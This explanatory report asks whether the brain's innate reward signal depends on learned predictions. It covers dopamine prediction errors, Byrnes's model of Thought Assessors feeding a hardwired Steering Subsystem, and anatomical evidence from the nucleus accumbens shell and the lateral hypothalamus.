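# Innate reward computed from learned predictions instead of external states

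## What reward means in learning theory and in the brain

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent (an animal, a robot or a program) can improve its behaviour by trial and error when its only guidance is a single number at each moment. This number is the reward, and training pushes the agent to obtain more of it. Here, "reward" always means this signal. In everyday speech and much of psychology, it means the thing that triggers the signal, such as a biscuit or a bonus.

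Textbooks treat the reward signal as given. The agent acts, the world changes, and the agent receives a number that depends on the world's new state. This is true of a game-playing program, because a programmer wrote the scoring rule. It is much less clearly true of an animal, because some part of the brain has to compute the reward from whatever information reaches it. Neuroscientists have not settled what that information is. One view is that it comes from the senses. Another is that fixed circuits deep in the brain also use the brain's own learned predictions, so a thought can be rewarding even when nothing outside has changed.

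### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a, and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. This condition, the Markov property, requires s to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. A reward function, r(s) or r(s, a), assigns a number to each state, or to each action taken in a state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and its task is to find a policy that maximizes reward over time.

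Immediate reward is a poor guide to action, as anyone in a dentist's chair knows. So most methods also estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come from there on:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E stands for the average over chance outcomes, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives another interpretation of γ, as the animal's chance of surviving each step. The discounted sum then equals the total reward the animal can expect before it dies.

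An endless sum looks impossible to learn. The Markov property rescues the situation, because it lets one fold everything after the next step into the value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, with T(s′|s) for the probability of moving from s to s′:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s) V(s′)

If the agent's estimates are right, the two sides agree on average. If they are wrong, the mismatch on any one step shows in which direction to correct them. That mismatch is the reward prediction error:

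δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In words, δ is the reward just received, plus the new estimate of future reward, minus the old estimate. The agent then changes V(s) by some fraction of δ.

Suppose someone walking down a street sees a café's sign for lemonade, goes in, gets a glass and drinks it. Drinking gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. Let γ be 0.9, let each correction be half of δ, and let all values start at zero. The value of the street stays near zero throughout, because walking down a street rarely leads to lemonade. The prediction errors are then as follows.

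| Visit | On seeing the sign | On getting the glass | On drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Third | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| After many visits | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many visits, but sold out | 8.1 | −9 (no glass comes) | none |

The error moves back from the drink to the earliest thing that predicts it. The reward is still 10 and still comes with the drink, so by the end, the error of 8.1 on seeing the sign comes entirely from a change in value.

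In an actor–critic system, the critic learns the value function and the actor chooses what to do. The same δ trains both, correcting the critic's predictions and making the actor more likely to repeat actions that led to better outcomes than predicted. Agents also differ in how they arrive at their values. A model-free agent stores values learned from experience, as in the table. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) describes a model-based agent as one that builds a model of its surroundings and searches it for the most rewarding option. If the café moves across the road, the model-free walker has to relearn the route by trial and error, whereas the model-based one can work out the new route as soon as it hears about the move.

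### The brain's version

The rest of this report refers to only a few brain structures. The cortex, the folded outer sheet, represents what an animal perceives, remembers and plans. The striatum, beneath it, takes input from nearly the whole cortex and helps to estimate value and choose actions. Its lower part includes the nucleus accumbens, where many neurons respond both to food and to cues for food. The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe, learns which sights and sounds go with danger or with something good. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors the body's needs, such as food, water, salt and warmth, and adjusts behaviour and hormones to meet them. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and runs breathing, swallowing and many reflexes. Its upper part, the midbrain, contains most of the neurons that make dopamine, a chemical that changes how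 other neurons respond and learn. Humans have only about 400,000 dopamine neurons by Diederen and Fletcher's count, but their fibres spread very widely. The route that seems to matter most for reward prediction errors runs from the ventral tegmental area, one of two main dopamine clusters, to the nucleus accumbens.

The link between these neurons and the equation dates from the 1990s. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, drew on recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired after the light instead. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice would have come. This drop came more than a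 second after the light, with no signal in between to mark the time. The lemonade table shows the same pattern.

Later experiments found a closer match between dopamine responses and δ. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes work from 2015 in which dopamine neurons subtracted expected reward from received reward, though division had seemed just as plausible beforehand. It also describes recordings from 2022 in which the response gradually shifted earlier, as in the middle rows of the table. Causal evidence comes from an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound that experimenters then add to the light, because the food is no surprise and δ is zero. When experimenters artificially excite dopamine neurons at that point, the rat does learn about the sound.

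The claim that dopamine neurons signal δ has held up well as a first approximation, but it is incomplete. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) traces the theory from the 1997 paper to a 2020 proposal that dopamine supports "distributional" reinforcement learning, in which the brain learns a spread of possible rewards as well as an average. Diederen and Fletcher also review evidence that dopamine carries prediction errors about things other than reward.

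Schultz and colleagues list what a neural system needs in order to compute the prediction error δ: access to a measure of reward, r, a signal for the change in predicted reward, a place to add the two, and a way to send the result to the sites of learning. They propose that dopamine neurons add the two signals, but they leave open where the measure of reward comes from.

### Rewards come from inside the animal

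The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent, an environment, and an arrow labelled "reward" running from the environment to the agent. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this "seriously misleading" as a picture of an animal. Juice becomes a reward only when something in the nervous system responds to it, so all of an animal's reward signals originate within its own body. They redraw the diagram with two environments. The external environment is the world, and the internal environment, which produces the reward, consists of the parts of the animal that the learning agent must take as given.

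Singh and colleagues tested whether evolution would favor rewarding exactly what helps an animal reproduce. They simulated agents in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness, standing in for reproductive success, went up by one for each time step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under each one for a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

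Many reward functions did better than any that rewarded fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and large positive rewards for not being hungry. It therefore penalised thirst, which had no direct bearing on fitness. Results peaked when the thirst penalty was 0.04, and agents penalised too heavily for thirst did not eat often enough. In a second experiment, food sat in boxes but appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes, so agents spent 10,000 steps opening empty ones and were ready when the food came.

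In Singh and colleagues' interpretation, innate reward captures what holds in every environment the species meets (water helps), while learned value captures what holds only in the current one (the water is in that corner). I think this account is mostly right, though incomplete.

It assumes a clear distinction between a fixed reward function and learned values, and an innate rule that took learned predictions as inputs would blur that distinction. Their definition allows such inputs but does not require them, because a reward function maps the agent's "state" to a number, and what counts as part of the state can vary with the agent's design.

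### Three things reward could depend on

Rewards arise inside the animal, but they could still depend on something outside it. For example, a signal produced in the brainstem might closely track the sugar in a drink. The lemonade example, this time with a hungry drinker, helps separate the possibilities.

Reward might depend on the external state, r(s). The reward for drinking lemonade would then depend on the sugar actually in it, and a sugar-free lemonade would give no reward however sweet it tasted. A programmer can write such a rule for a simulated world, but an animal has no direct access to the external state, so for a brain the rule can only be an idealisation.

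Observation-based reward, r(o), depends on sensor readings. For example, if reward depends on the tongue's sweetness receptors, anything that activates them produces reward, so a sugar-free drink works as well as a sugary one. A sufficiently capable agent could also get reward by tampering with the sensor.

Prediction-based reward, g(p, b), applies a fixed rule g to learned predictions p and the state of the body b. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes that the brain works partly like this. In his model, learned predictors called Thought Assessors send their output to a largely hardwired Steering Subsystem. Suppose p is expected sweetness and b is hunger, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule is 10 × p × b. If a hungry person (b = 1) on a bus remembers a café and p rises to 0.8, the reward is 8, even though the person hasn't tasted anything. After a large lunch, b is 0.1 and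 the same memory produces a reward of 0.8.

If the "state" includes the whole brain, then p and b are part of s, and g(p, b) is formally just another r(s). But g(p, b) still differs from r(o) because the predictions change as the animal learns. The same drink, on the same tongue and in the same body, can bring a different reward next year under g(p, b), but not under r(o). The two functions also differ in whether a thought on a bus can bring any reward.

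### Why a burst of dopamine does not settle it

Dopamine neurons respond when an animal sees a cue for something good, but this response doesn't show whether reward is computed from predictions. When the experienced walker sees the lemonade sign, the standard account gives r = 0 and an error of 8.1, all of it from the rise in value. If reward is prediction-based, some or all of that 8.1 could be in r instead, and the recorded burst would be the same.

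Recording more carefully from the same neurons may not help much, since Diederen and Fletcher report that dopamine neurons themselves help compute the error. An electrode there records the sum of the terms rather than each term separately. The problem is worse in people, because brain scanners measure blood oxygen over seconds, in small midbrain regions where only some of the cells make dopamine.

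A dopamine response can depend on something the animal has inferred without the reward itself depending on it. Diederen and Fletcher describe an experiment in which mice smelled an odour that was followed by a reward on 90% of trials, after a delay that varied. The longer a mouse waited, the more likely it was that no reward would come, and the rewards that came latest produced the largest dopamine responses. A model reproduced this by making the value estimate, but not the reward term, depend on the mouse's belief about which kind of trial it was in.

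In theory, the two accounts differ because prediction-based reward can give a daydream net reinforcement and value alone cannot. For simplicity, let γ = 1, and suppose that the thought of lemonade raises the value estimate from 0 to 8 before the person's attention drifts back to the traffic. If only value is involved, the errors are +8 and then −8, which cancel. The same holds for any train of thought that ends where it began, because the changes in value add up to zero and the sum of the errors equals the sum of the rewards. An experiment that measures only the first burst misses this difference. Better evidence would come from signals upstream of the dopamine neurons, or from cues whose effect changes with the body's needs before the animal has had any chance to relearn their value. In the latter case, though, a model-based critic could sometimes produce the same change by looking ahead.

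## Byrnes's circuit: learned predictors feeding a fixed reward system

If some of an animal's reward comes from its own predictions, those predictions have to reach a fixed circuit in a form the circuit can use. Byrnes explains how this might work in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of essays first published in 2022 and revised in 2026. He asks how to make artificial general intelligence (AI that can do everything people can do with their intelligence) safe if its learning methods resemble the brain's, so about half of the series is neuroscience.

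The circuit is Byrnes's hypothesis. He says it reflects his current beliefs, not a consensus, and that he has worked through its behaviour in his head but has not simulated it. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who endorses the general framework in the magazine Asterisk, calls it "far from validated in its details".

### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part must learn its content. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he groups the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and hippocampus as the Learning Subsystem. These and a few smaller regions make up over 90% of the brain. Byrnes holds that they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are random early in life and become useful only as experience adjusts billions or trillions of connections. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, and the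 genome specifies most of its circuits.

Byrnes thinks that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems. His division of the brain resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which newer layers sit on top of a reptilian core, but he rejects that theory's account of how the brain evolved.

Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", a programmer's term for code that implements specific practical rules, such as which form to attach to a tax return in Texas. The brain's equivalents would be rules like "when cold, get goosebumps", or "when undernourished, produce a feeling of hunger, reward the cortex for getting food, and cut back on growth". Some rules produce behaviour directly. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead seems to connect straight to one that makes the mouse run. Other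 rules send training signals, including reward, to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason people and squirrels learn such different things with broadly similar kinds of cortex. In his deliberately oversimplified version, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

A hardwired rule needs an input that the genome can specify. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent an expanding dark blob overhead, but the genome can't specify which neurons will do so, and therefore can't connect them to the circuit that makes the mouse run away. Byrnes argues that this is why the Steering Subsystem has its own sensory processing, including a separate visual area in the midbrain. This processing can detect looming shapes, tastes and pain, but people are also motivated by debts, exam grades and sweaters, and evolution could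 not have supplied a detector for each of those.

The premise that the cortex learns from scratch is controversial. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly would probably support it. He expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to reject it, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. A reader of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 4. The short-term predictor* suggested a compromise in which the network mostly learns from scratch, but the genome hardwires a few connections to get it started. Byrnes doubted this but said it would change little, since the genome still could not rely on what any particular neuron would come to represent.

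That reply seems right for debts and sweaters, where even Pinker would presumably not expect an innate module. The dispute matters more for something like social status. If the cortex contained an innate module for status, a hardwired rule could take its input from there without a learned predictor in between.

### The scorecard

Byrnes's go-between is a set of perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, the Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from whatever the world-model in the cortex currently represents, which Byrnes calls a thought. The thought could be a perception, a memory or a plan. Each assessor outputs a single number, which predicts one particular signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps, for crying, for a sweet taste or for releasing the stress hormone cortisol. Byrnes calls the whole list of numbers a scorecard. With z for the thought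 and w for the adjustable connection strengths, it is

p = (p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = f(z; w)

The scorecard's headings are innate, so everyone has a predictor for goosebumps, but the brain learns how to score thoughts under each heading. No one has a predictor for debt. If debt makes someone anxious, it is because thoughts about debt have come to raise the scores for cortisol, a racing heart and so on. The fixed rules can respond to those scores without representing debt.

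Byrnes compares the training to a teaching assistant who starts out giving random grades and a professor who corrects the worst of them until the assistant grades sensibly. The professor's role is easy to hardwire because it only requires the right answer in hindsight. For example, when an animal gets an electric shock, an innate circuit makes it freeze, and the same signal can train the freezing predictor to become active a moment earlier next time.

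The assessors take their input from thoughts, so imagination can change their scores too. Suppose someone has learned to cry at the thought of kittens shivering in the rain. The neurons that represent the kittens help this person recognise and reason about such a scene, but they also send input to the crying predictor. The person can therefore bring on tears by imagining the scene, even though nobody can cry simply by deciding to, as they can wiggle a thumb.

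One assessor predicts valence, the signal for whether the current thought is good or bad overall, and corresponds roughly to the critic in an actor–critic system. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes calls its output the valence prediction and the other assessors' outputs visceral predictions, and says that, for his purposes, the scorecard is the only information about the future that the Steering Subsystem has. Innate rules can therefore respond to what a person foresees about a wedding or a mortgage only through the numbers on the scorecard.

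In each cycle, the cortex produces a thought and the assessors score it. The Steering Subsystem combines the scores with information about the body, such as pain and hunger, and with input from its own senses. It then produces hormones, involuntary reactions and a signal that Byrnes calls the actual valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists, brings up related thoughts and can control the muscles. If it is very low, the cortex drops the thought and generates another. A person compares two plans, such as going to the gym and going to a café, by thinking of one and then the other.

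### A predictor that trains on its own output

Byrnes builds the assessors from a simpler part, the short-term predictor. His example is a golfer who often hears a shout of "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits him in the face, and who learns to flinch at the shout. The predictor has three connections to the rest of the brain. Context signals bring in anything that might be useful, including sights, sounds and the knowledge that one is playing golf. The output is the prediction. The supervisor signal arrives a little later and gives the correct answer. In the simplest version, the predictor strengthens whichever context signals tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor. (The figure of 0.3 seconds is only an example.)

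This is supervised learning, which can be much faster than reinforcement learning because the feedback includes what the learner should have done, not only how well it did.

A lead of 0.3 seconds is enough time to flinch but not to prepare to digest a meal. To make the predictor work further ahead, Byrnes connects it in a loop with a switch. For example, the output might control the production of digestive enzymes. Most of the time the switch is in "defer-to-predictor mode", in which the Steering Subsystem produces whatever amount the predictor suggests and sends the same number back as the supervisor signal. If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, an innate circuit moves the switch to "override mode" and turns production up, regardless of the predictor's output. If production has continued for a long time and no food has arrived, an override turns it down.

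Byrnes describes the loop mostly in words. A simple version in symbols, with one time step equal to the predictor's lead, is

w ← w + α (sₜ₊₁ − pₜ) xₜ

where xₜ is the context at time t, pₜ = w·xₜ is the output, α is the learning rate and s is the supervisor signal:

- in override mode, sₜ₊₁ = Rₜ₊₁, a value that the Steering Subsystem sets by its own rules;
- in defer-to-predictor mode, sₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁, the predictor's own next output.

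Override mode trains the predictor to reach R just before the override comes. Defer-to-predictor mode trains it to keep its output steady, because the error is then pₜ₊₁ − pₜ. The later output is always the target for the earlier one, so new information corrects old predictions.

With no reward and no discounting, the textbook prediction error δ is pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, so Byrnes treats this mode as a version of temporal-difference learning, which trains each estimate on the one after it. With enough experience, the two kinds of training together push the predictor to output the average value of the next override, however far off that override is.

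### Going upstairs for a sweater

In Byrnes's main example, someone downstairs feels cold, thinks of a cosy sweater and spends thirty seconds going upstairs to put it on. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits that respond to warmth and touch override the valence with a high value. The climb is harder to explain, because the person keeps going before the brainstem has any evidence that something good is happening. In the model, the valence prediction is positive during the climb and the Steering Subsystem defers to it, so the actual valence is also positive and the person continues with the plan.

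Suppose, for example, that the override is 10, α is 0.5, and the only relevant context is the idea "I'm fetching my sweater", which counts as 1 from when the person has the idea until the sweater is on, and as 0 otherwise. The prediction during the climb is then w, which starts at zero. On the first trip the person needs some other reason to go, such as a parent's instruction.

| Trip | Valence on the stairs | Next supervisor signal | Error | New w |
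|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many trips | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After many trips, but the sweater is missing | 10 | 0 (no override) | −10 | 5 |

In the last row, the person finds an empty drawer and gives up the idea, so the prediction falls to 0. That 0 becomes the target for the previous prediction, so the predictor learns from the drop without any override.

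The valence rises along the whole staircase after a single trip, whereas in the lemonade example the error moved back one stage per visit. If each stage lasts 0.3 seconds, the climb has 100 stages, and a predictor with separate context for each stage would need about 100 trips before anything changed at the bottom of the stairs. Byrnes points out that people can plan a holiday a month ahead without ten million rehearsals. He explains that an idea like "I'm fetching my sweater" is active both during the climb and at the end, so what the predictor learns at the end also applies during the climb. This requires the world-model to have already learned an idea that covers the whole episode.

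Byrnes's predictor also estimates the value of the next override, whereas a textbook value function estimates the sum of the rewards to come. Suppose that a cup of tea worth 6 follows the sweater. Without discounting, the textbook value at the bottom of the stairs is 16. In Byrnes's model it is 10, because the sweater is the next override. He thinks the brain is closer to his version, because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. This is weak evidence, as he partly concedes by noting that each version can reproduce the other if reward can depend on value. For example, setting r = R − V(s′) in the textbook formula, with no discounting, gives δ = R − V(s), which is the error in override mode. Whether reward "depends on a prediction" is therefore partly a matter of notation, and the more substantial question is what determines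 R.

Byrnes adds that the switch is probably not all-or-nothing, and that the brain may use a weighted average of the prediction and the override. He also argues that learning must sometimes pause. If a phone alarm interrupts someone who is trying out a step in a mathematical proof, the change in valence isn't evidence of whether the step was a good idea, so the brain should skip that update.

Such pauses in learning would complicate one way of telling the two accounts of reward apart. If only value is involved, the lemonade daydream's errors of +8 and −8 cancel only when learning is on at both moments. If learning pauses when attention returns to the traffic, the −8 has no effect, and the daydream leaves a net gain even though no prediction has entered the reward.

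### Laughing alone in bed

The sweater's override depends on warmth and touch, so a textbook reward could produce the same effect. Byrnes's more distinctive claim is that an override can depend on other learned predictions, so that R = g(p, b), where p includes the visceral predictions. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, he says that the reward function governs when and how valence enters override mode, so in his terms g is the reward function and R is the reward.

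Byrnes's example is laughter. *A Theory of Laughter* adopts the old idea that laughter evolved as a signal of play. Young animals practise for real fights by play-fighting, and a signal such as a dog's play bow or a rat's ultrasonic chirp makes the play less likely to turn into a real fight. Byrnes proposes an innate rule that when the hypothalamus and brainstem have some evidence of danger and stronger evidence of safety, the animal laughs and feels more energetic and less worried.

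"Evidence" here means bodily signals, not conscious beliefs. Roughly, these are the signals that would speed up the heart and those that would calm it. When friends tickle someone, the startling touch provides the first kind, and knowing that the others are friends provides the second. In conversation, the first kind can come from embarrassment, confusion or breaking a taboo.

Now suppose that someone alone in bed remembers something funny. The memory raises predicted bodily arousal to 0.4 and predicted calm to 0.7. Nothing in the body contradicts either prediction, so the Steering Subsystem defers to both. Suppose also that laughter requires arousal of at least 0.15 and a higher level of calm, and that laughing overrides the valence with a value of 5. The person laughs, which puts valence in override mode while arousal and calm stay in defer-to-predictor mode. The model allows this because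 each signal has its own switch. If the valence prediction was 1, the error is +4, and the person learns that this memory is worth returning to, even though nothing outside them has changed.

The example illustrates the proposal but is only weak evidence for it. On the standard account, the reward in bed could be zero. The memory could still feel pleasant because of value left over from earlier laughs, and the laugh could be a conditioned response.

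The laughter rule is uncertain as well. Marblestone writes that researchers have found circuits for it in tickled rats, but Byrnes says he could not identify the neurons that implement it. He also concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of making the rule unfalsifiable. A commenter on *A Theory of Laughter* said that making up a joke feels like looking for tension between two interpretations of what someone has said, without keeping track of danger or safety. The commenter did find "arousal" a better fit than "danger".

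Valence in this model resembles both a textbook reward and a textbook value but matches neither. It resembles a reward when an innate rule sets it, as when someone stubs a toe, and a value when it reflects something still to come, as when someone takes the stairs to get a sweater. But the reward-like part can depend on memories and expectations. The value-like part also serves a function that textbooks assign to reward, because the cortex learns to produce high-valence thoughts however the valence was set. As a result, the same person can enjoy golf when thinking about it one way and dislike it when thinking about it another way.

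Byrnes's main evidence that valence also depends on the body is an experiment in which rats avoided a cue for salt, then approached it after being made to feel short of salt.

### Whether a larger state already covers this

If the state includes the whole brain, g(p, b) is just another r(s), so a specialist in reinforcement learning might object that none of this needs a new kind of reward. Byrnes writes that standard formalisms "don't even acknowledge the existence" of rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking. This fairly describes how people normally use the formalisms, but it understates what the mathematics allows.

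Still, the larger state makes it hard to separate the agent from its environment. A Markov decision process is used to find the best policy for a given environment, which requires varying the policy while the environment stays fixed. But the thought z and the connection strengths w belong to the agent. If they are also part of the state, changing how the agent thinks changes what determines its reward.

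We can make the problem well defined again by treating the cortex as the agent and the Thought Assessors as part of the "internal environment", which for Singh and colleagues already includes some of the animal's brain. The cortex's reward function then changes during the animal's lifetime, partly because of what the cortex chose to do and think about.

So the objection is right about notation, but it leaves an empirical question open. Suppose two equally cold people hear "Your sweater is in the dryer", but only one of them understands English. If reward depends only on the senses and the body, it has to be the same for both, because they hear the same sound and their bodies are in the same state. If it depends on predictions, it can differ, because only one of them now expects to be warm. A difference in their eagerness would not show which account is right, since their values would differ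 on either one. The evidence would have to be a difference in the reward itself.

A reward that depends on what the animal has learned would be better evidence than one that only changes over a lifetime. Change alone would not be enough, because the hypothalamus and brainstem have some plasticity of their own, as Marblestone notes, and could become more or less sensitive to warmth without input from the cortex.

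### How overrides correct false predictions

A more serious worry is that the loop could sustain a baseless prediction. In defer-to-predictor mode, the supervisor signal is a copy of the prediction. A predictor that outputs 7 for no good reason gets 7 back, so the error is zero and the predictor doesn't change. A reward built on such a prediction could keep an animal returning to a thought that never leads to anything. Byrnes accepts that this can happen in principle. If an override always matched the predictor's existing output, he says, the predictor would keep outputting its random starting value forever.

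In his model, the remedy is that overrides depend partly on facts that the predictor doesn't control. He illustrates this with digestive enzymes, on a scale where each override is either 0 or 10. Suppose the predictor outputs 2 in some situation, and this is usually too much, so 90% of the overrides are 0. The average override is then 1, and the output drifts down. Lower output causes fewer overrides of 0. At an output of 1.7, 83% are 0 and 17% are 10, which gives an average of 1.7, and the drift stops. The output can settle only where it matches the average override from the innate circuit, although it isn't a forecast in the ordinary sense, because it affects which override comes next.

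Byrnes thinks a story from the psychiatrist David Burns shows an override in a person. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and afterwards he loved working on ladders. In Byrnes's interpretation, the fear predictors kept producing the same output because nothing in the situation had changed. Eventually an innate circuit stopped deferring to them and returned his heart rate and stress hormones to normal, and the predictors learned from the resulting error. Byrnes would be less confident of a lasting effect if Burns had left the ladder the instant he felt calm, because the predictors would have had little time to learn. The story fits the model, but it is a single anecdote, and other theories of exposure therapy could also explain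 it.

The same process could correct a prediction-based reward. Suppose that after each laugh in bed, an innate circuit resets arousal to zero because nothing has happened. With α at 0.5, the arousal prediction falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after the first laugh and to 0.1 after the second. This is below the threshold of 0.15, so the third time the person remembers the joke, they don't laugh and get no reward.

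How well this works depends on what independent evidence the Steering Subsystem has. It should work well for food, warmth and pain, which innate circuits can detect directly and often, but less well for something like an absent colleague's admiration, which no innate circuit can detect. In that case the override would have to rely on other learned predictions, and two mistaken predictions might support each other for a long time. The model doesn't rule this out. Whether it happens would depend on which signals can override which, and Byrnes mostly leaves that unspecified.

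### What Marblestone adds

Marblestone was already sympathetic to this kind of theory, having proposed in 2016 that evolution had equipped the brain with many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. In support of Byrnes, he cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions contain many specialised innate rules, but it provides little evidence about whether the rules take learned predictions as inputs.

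His songbird example is more relevant to that question. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. During practice, its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The same note could therefore produce different signals in two birds that learned from different tutors, or in one bird when practising and when singing to a potential mate.

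Marblestone suggests that the bird has learned something like a Thought Assessor for how well its song matches the tutor's. The evidence indicates that learned content can enter the computation of a reward signal. It gives less support to Byrnes's particular circuit, because comparing a sound with a memory differs from predicting an innate bodily reaction and passing that prediction to a hardwired rule. Marblestone expects testing the details to take large brain-mapping projects, and probably more than a few years.

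## The wiring from cortex, striatum and amygdala down to hypothalamus and brainstem

Anatomists can already check parts of Byrnes's circuit. If learned predictors in the striatum and amygdala inform hardwired circuits below them, then axons, the long fibres that carry neurons' signals, must run from the predictors to those circuits. Separate axons must carry separate predictions, or a fixed rule could not treat expected salt differently from expected pain. The hypothalamus must also be able to influence the dopamine neurons, and each predictor must receive a correction suited to what it predicts. Anatomists have found many descending axons, but there is less evidence about what they carry, and some of it suggests that the hypothalamus does part of the learning itself.

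### Swanson's map

In *Cerebral hemisphere regulation of motivated behavior* (2000), the neuroanatomist Larry Swanson described the behaviour control column, a chain of cell groups running from the front of the hypothalamus back into the midbrain. Groups near the front control eating, drinking, defence and mating. Groups near the back, including the two main dopamine clusters, control exploring and foraging, which an animal has to do whatever its goal. *Characterization of a mammalian prosencephalic functional plan* contrasts the column with an older division of the hypothalamus into zones, whose borders anatomists often drew arbitrarily.

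According to Swanson, nearly every part of the cerebral hemispheres sends axons to this column. Cortical neurons release glutamate, which excites their targets. Striatal neurons release GABA, which inhibits them. Neurons in the pallidum, a region that receives much of the striatum's output, also release GABA, but the striatum inhibits the pallidum, so striatal activity can lift the pallidum's brake on the column. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition. As a simplified sum, the activity h of one cell group in the column is

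h = c − as − (k − ms)

where c is excitation from the cortex, s is striatal activity, a is the strength of the direct striatal connection, k is the pallidum's inhibition at rest, and m is how strongly the striatum reduces it. Striatal activity lowers h by the direct route and raises it through the pallidum. The wiring alone therefore does not tell us whether a striatal signal will start a behaviour or stop it, and Swanson left open how the routes work together.

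Swanson also counts more tissue as striatum than most people do, including the lateral septum and part of the amygdala. Byrnes places his Thought Assessors in this "extended striatum". In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he guesses that the valence prediction takes up perhaps 20% of this region in rodents, while each of the hundreds of visceral predictions takes up a tiny fraction of a percent. If so, most injections and lesions would affect many assessors at once.

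Wiring maps are also limited evidence in general, because brain regions can have so many connections that almost any theory could be matched to one. Hahn and Swanson (2015), in *Connections of the juxtaventromedial region of the lateral hypothalamic area*, identified several hundred connections of one small part of the rat hypothalamus, and warned that so many connections make it risky to predict what the region does.

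### From the accumbens shell to the lateral hypothalamus

The best-studied pathway runs from the shell of the nucleus accumbens, its inner and lower rim, to the lateral hypothalamus, a region long associated with hunger. Researchers discovered the pathway's function partly by accident, according to Baldo (2023), *Ann E. Kelley and Nucleus Accumbens ‘Supervision’ of the Hypothalamus*. Carmen Maldonado-Irizarry, a graduate student of Ann Kelley, was injecting glutamate blockers into the accumbens to study spatial learning when she noticed that the rats ate voraciously once back in their home cages.

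The most sensitive site was the inner part of the shell. Blocking glutamate there, which removes excitation from shell neurons, made rats that had eaten their fill start eating again. Inactivating the lateral hypothalamus at the same time almost eliminated the effect. Stratford and Kelley (1999) then produced the same feeding by inhibiting the shell directly, and found that the lateral hypothalamus contained high levels of a protein that marks recent neural activity. Shell neurons normally seem to inhibit the lateral hypothalamus, so it becomes more active when they are silenced.

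The effect is fairly specific. *Ventral striatal control of appetitive motivation* (Kelley, 2004) reports that inhibiting the shell made rats consume more chow and sugar but not more salt or saccharin, and that blocking glutamate there did not make them drink more water or gnaw more wood. *Direct hypothalamic and indirect … control of accumbens signaling* (Urstadt and Stanley, 2015) describes a test of whether inactivating the hypothalamus reduces feeding just by making a rat too ill to eat. Experimenters triggered feeding from the shell on one side of the brain and dampened the hypothalamus on either the same side or the opposite side. Only the same-side injection reduced feeding.

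Drugs act for many minutes on every cell nearby. For finer control, O'Connor, Kremer and colleagues (2015), in *Accumbal D1R Neurons Projecting to Lateral Hypothalamus Authorize Feeding*, put light-sensitive proteins into chosen neurons in mice, so that light could switch them on or off within milliseconds. They first injected a dye into the lateral hypothalamus, which travelled back along the axons and marked 1,246 neurons in the nucleus accumbens shell. Of these, 1,173 carried the D1 dopamine receptor. They then recorded from nine D1 neurons in the shell while mice licked a fat solution from a tube. Five clearly fired less when a bout of licking began, and eight fired more when it ended. The experiments with light tested whether those changes cause eating to start and stop.

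| What O'Connor and colleagues did | What the mice did |
|---|---|
| Silenced D1 shell neurons in well-fed mice | Drank more |
| Silenced them, then distracted the mouse with a half-second audiovisual stimulus | Broke off less often than control mice |
| Excited the neurons' endings in the lateral hypothalamus | Drank less, even after 24 hours without food |
| Excited those endings for half a second after the third lick | Often stopped licking at once |
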